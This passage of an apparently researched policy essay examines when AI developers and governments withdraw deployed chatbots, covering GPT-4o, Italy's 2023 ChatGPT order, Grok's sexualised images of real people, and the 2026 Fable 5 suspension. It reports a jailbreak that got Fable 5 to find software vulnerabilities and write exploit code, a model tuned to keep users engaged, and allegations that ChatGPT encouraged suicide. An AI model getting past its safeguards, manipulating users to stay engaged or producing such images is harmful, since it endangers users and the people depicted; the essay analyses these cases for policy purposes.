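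The gap depends only on *F*, which is close to zero when an update is a few days old and the previous version is still available. OpenAI therefore had no reason to demand more evidence for the April 2025 rollback than it should have demanded before the launch. *F* grows as people build habits and software around a model, so developers have good reason to examine a new model most closely in its first weeks. They can keep *F* low by giving notice, leaving older versions available and making it easy to move saved work to another model.

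The removal threshold also depends on whose losses the developer counts in *F*. If users would lose 5 in the example and the company 10, the threshold is 30% when the developer counts only its users' losses and 50% when it adds its own. A developer that says it is keeping a faulty model online for its users' sake should use the lower threshold.

GPT-4o gives some idea of how much stricter the standard for releasing a model is than the standard for keeping one online. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. By the same standard, OpenAI would have withdrawn GPT-4o in October 2025, when it published clinicians' ratings that favoured GPT-5, but it kept GPT-4o online for about another three and a half months.

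Part of that delay was defensible after the protests in August, and OpenAI was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. But a month's notice would have given people time to adjust, so it's hard to see how the disruption to users justifies all of the delay.

Developers routinely retire old models, because running many versions takes computing power and staff time that they would rather devote to the latest. Removals therefore tend to follow the product schedule, and developers may remove a dangerous model that few people use sooner than an equally dangerous but popular one. If harm is proportional to use, the popular model should go first.

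### Competition and revenue

The influence of revenue is easiest to see in what developers choose to measure. An A/B test that counts how often people return favours chatbots that are hard to stop using. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in tests of the April update had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, and that the staff who shaped the model's behaviour had found it too eager to keep the conversation going. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT told employees that October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that one of the company's goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Five months earlier, OpenAI had promised to give less weight to such numbers. A growth target gives the people who decide on launches a reason to prefer the more engaging model, though it doesn't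 prove that anyone ignored a safety problem.

Revenue is a less convincing explanation for keeping GPT-4o. If 0.1% of 800 million users chose it each day, that was about 800,000 people. If all of them had paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, or about 1% of its annualized revenue of roughly $20 billion at the time. Fear of another public revolt among subscribers probably mattered more than the lost subscriptions.

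Competition has also shaped the written rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic make their caution depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly what it is doing. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the February 2026 revision of the company's rules by arguing that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

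There is also some evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two smaller GPT-6 models within a single month, but it still cancelled GPT-6.1. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards, had stopped some training of its newest model for two weeks, and was postponing its largest planned training run. These decisions cost money and delayed its work in a close race. However, they followed serious and embarrassing incidents, so they show that a company can hold back when the danger is obvious, but not what it does when the evidence is weak and private.

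OpenAI and Microsoft both call for common rules. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants all developers to prove that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, and says it will start on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) describes a race "being run without rules" and calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release.

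A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, but these proposals mostly cover building and launching more powerful models. A company that withdraws a faulty chatbot can lose customers to rivals, just like one that delays a launch. To protect such a company, developers would have to agree on what level of harm requires any of them to restrict or withdraw a model already in use, and on who measures that harm.

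## When governments order a chatbot offline

Governments can hold every company to the same limit, which no single developer can do. They can also make serious mistakes, because officials usually know less about a model than its developer does and don't bear the loss when users are suddenly without it.

A reasonable standard for forcing a chatbot offline has four conditions. First, the government has evidence of serious harm or danger, which the developer can examine and answer. Second, the chatbot adds to the danger, which it hardly does if people can do the same thing with other chatbots that the order doesn't cover. Third, a narrower order couldn't stop the harm in time. Fourth, the order states what the developer has to do to have it lifted. In an emergency, the government can issue the order first and provide the evidence within a few days.

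### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Its legal grounds went well beyond the leak. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and didn't check ages, although its own terms required users to be at least 13. ChatGPT's statements about people were also sometimes false. European privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, so hallucination was one of the grounds for the order.

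The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. Within about a week, it had met the authority by video and asked it to lift the order.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on people's data, link to a notice for users at sign-up, and let users and non-users object. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to add an age check and give people a way to correct false statements about themselves. OpenAI had more time for the other two conditions, a plan for stronger age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media.

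The Garante's condition about false statements was a practical way to deal with a fault that nobody could repair. If the technology didn't allow OpenAI to correct someone's data, the company had to erase it. OpenAI had some chance of meeting this condition because the Garante never required ChatGPT to stop hallucinating.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April with an opt-out form and a longer privacy policy, and OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The age check was weaker because new users had to confirm their date of birth, and a child can type in a false one. Florida's attorney general alleged in 2026 that children under 13 could still register that way.

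The Garante did well on the last part of the standard because OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do and by when. It is less clear that the block was necessary. The Garante could have set the same deadlines while ChatGPT stayed online, though OpenAI might then have moved more slowly. Economists disagree about how much the block harmed Italians.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month media campaign. A court in Rome annulled both on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that the case belonged to Ireland because the Irish data protection authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the legal grounds remain unsettled.

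The ruling concerned the fine, not the 2023 block, which the Garante imposed when OpenAI had no recognised base in Europe. A national authority that wanted to block the company's chatbot today would normally have to go through Ireland's privacy regulator. European privacy law still lets it act alone in urgent cases, but for no more than three months.

### Grok's pictures of real people

In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

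Malaysia's regulator had first tried the narrower step of warning the company, according to Trajano (2026) in *Grok*. It found that Grok's safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after they appeared. Such reports do little for the person pictured, because others may already have copied the image.

The block, however, cut off much more than the faulty function. xAI could have disabled the editing of people's pictures and kept everything else running, much as Google did in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. A government can tell internet providers to block a foreign service, but only the company can switch off one of its functions. A complete block may therefore be the narrowest measure available to a government whose warnings the company has ignored.

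xAI had limited Grok's image generation and editing the week before, and on 14 January it went further, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It said Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. But The Washington Times (2026) noted a day later that, according to several reports, this wasn't yet working. A regulator that had relied on the announcement would have lifted its block too early.

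Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place. The regulator said it would keep monitoring it, Bernama reported. Indonesia restored access at the start of February, after X Corp, which runs the social network, sent the government a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for dealing with incidents. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", ANTARA reported. He said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations.

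These blocks had the strongest grounds of the three cases. The victims had never agreed to any risk, the pictures themselves were the evidence, and nobody had to argue about whether Grok had made them. The conditions for restoring access were looser than Italy's, since both governments relied at first on X's assurances.

It is harder to say how much the blocks achieved, because Britain was also investigating Grok and criticism was worldwide, so xAI might have restricted the images anyway. Trajano warns that when countries act separately, users may get round the restrictions and harmful material may move to places with weaker rules.

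### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

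On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US citizens could legally have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone and kept its older models online.

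The government gave several reasons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

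The officials' most serious claim, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), is that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If that is right, anyone could have obtained abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. A government that believed this could hardly wait for a long technical review, and it might have had intelligence about foreign hackers that it couldn't share. Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed their first warnings.

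Anthropic and people close to it dispute most of this. They told Fox Business that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. They also said the company had never refused to fix anything. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company objected that this didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The objection is sound if the standard is that any jailbreak justifies a recall, since every developer's models can be jailbroken. But it doesn't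 address the concern of officials who believed this jailbreak was broad.

### Whether the suspension made anyone safer

Anthropic tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have done the same work with a model that was still online. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company that the order didn't cover.

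This would be a strong case against the order if an outsider had run the tests, but Anthropic ran them and wanted its product back. The tests also covered only what Amazon had reported, not everything the technique might have produced. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison of four leading models, also found Fable 5's safeguards among the strongest. But Anthropic had changed them by then, so the comparison can't show who was right in June.

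On 26 June the government allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users see a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many, but even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of every million coding requests used the technique, and the classifier wrongly stopped an extra 1% of the others, it would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 100 for each attack. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users found coding more restricted and basic questions about biology blocked.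 Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests, so those users get a weaker answer rather than none. But if Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing new, they get weaker answers in exchange for very little extra safety.

On the public evidence, this order fits the standard least well of the three cases. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger, so the company had little to respond to. The condition the official described to Axios, stronger government defences, was also outside the company's control. Whether a narrower measure would have been enough depends on the disputed phone calls. If Anthropic dismissed a request to pause and repair the model, officials had more reason to compel the company.

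The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Reuters reported that the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Export-control experts pointed out that users reach such models remotely and that the rules don't cover remote access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that a hosted model's weights stay on servers in the United States, so officials have to treat access itself as an export. Reddie adds that Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone may also have served a political purpose. Because Anthropic complied and negotiated, the dispute ended without a court ruling on the department's authority.

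| Order | What it covered | What went offline | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2023 | Use of data about people in Italy | ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | Seven measures with a deadline |
| Indonesia, January 2026 | Grok | All of Grok in Indonesia | About 3 weeks | Written commitments, with checks to follow |
| Malaysia, January 2026 | Grok | All of Grok in Malaysia | 12 days | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place |
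| United States, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Both models, for everyone | 19 days for Fable 5 | A new classifier and closer cooperation |

In every case in the table, people lost more access than the fault required. If a developer can switch off one function or block one group of users, a government can order a narrower shutdown. But checking every user's nationality would intrude on users' privacy, so it isn't obvious that developers should build every such control.

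### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how bad the jailbreak was, and neither side had an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
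- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In the draft Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or well known it is.

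Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate level 0. Amazon's finding would also rate level 0 if Anthropic's account of its tests is right, but it would score highly on at least the first two criteria if the officials' account is right.

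The first criterion gives regulators a way to apply the second part of the standard, which requires that the model add to the danger. But it also lets the baseline rise. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than its rivals when jailbroken, none of them will score highly, even though attackers end up with far better tools than they had two years earlier. Regulators could limit this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date.

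The scale doesn't help anyone decide who should have access to a model, which was part of Lutnick's concern. Anthropic also didn't set a level on the scale at which it would withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, the company promises to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately. These could include a shutdown, but the company doesn't commit to one.

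### Who can order a withdrawal now

The European Union has the most explicit power. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it can mean disabling it for those who already have it, so switching off a hosted chatbot is closer to a recall.

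The Act is oddly vague about when the Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission needs only to consider this "necessary and appropriate", whereas to require measures that reduce a risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, based on its own evaluation. It may first hold a formal dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and it would be sensible to do so unless people are in immediate danger.

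An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and gives European authorities a specific law to use if another case like Grok's arises.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no power to remove a model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable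 risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

SB 53 could still affect whether a model is withdrawn, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a company's promise to shut a model down under certain conditions partly enforceable. Of the five large developers compared earlier, only xAI had a fairly clear rule of this kind. The law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so separate suicides wouldn't count even if there were more than 50.

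### What a court could order

American courts can award damages after harm has occurred, and they can issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or to stop doing it. Before granting a permanent injunction, a court usually considers whether money could make up for the harm, how much hardship the order would cause each side, and whether the order would serve the public. A judge asked to shut down ChatGPT would therefore have to consider the people who benefit from it.

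Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, is an example of what a state asks for. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. It seeks permanent injunctions against the unfair and deceptive practices it describes, and specifically against collecting the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

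Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or about 1% of a year's revenue for a company taking in $20 billion.

Florida asks the court to find that the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community that a court can order someone to end. It doesn't ask the court to take ChatGPT offline, but a judge who accepted the nuisance claim in full could in theory stop the distribution. The state also alleges that OpenAI could have used safer designs and still offered a chatbot. If that is true, a court can choose a milder remedy and order OpenAI to repair ChatGPT.

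### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

After the June directive, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

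The idea of requiring evidence before mass use goes back at least to February 2023, when Rempel Garner and Marcus, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, compared chatbots to new medicines, which companies test on small groups before regulators approve them for general sale. They wanted governments to consider pausing large-scale releases until a similar system existed, while research continued. Such a system puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic complained in June that the government hadn't met its own.

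David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that large companies favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and it has some merit. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million pays 20%. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York does below $500 million in revenue, but a company just above that line would still pay 4%. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the same worry, that only a few models would get through, though it concludes that any government intervention should at least follow a predictable process.

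The suspension of Fable 5 weakens Sacks's side of the argument. According to Axios, Sacks had secured voluntary testing in Trump's executive order on AI and kept licensing out. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models anyway. Without a statute, officials used an older power in a new way against a company the administration was already fighting. A statute could restrain officials as well as developers, but it could also make such orders routine, and the same officials might apply it just as selectively.

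Most of what Amodei proposes would take effect before a model reaches the public, so it would do little about a chatbot such as GPT-4o, whose faults became clear after people were attached to it. A law on withdrawal would need its own rules about evidence, narrower measures and the conditions for return. It could also set a time limit, as European privacy law does for urgent national orders. For example, an emergency order could expire after two weeks unless the government had shown its evidence to a judge, in private if necessary. Under that rule, someone independent would have had to examine the Fable 5 jailbreak by 26 June, the day the Commerce Department began to relax its controls.
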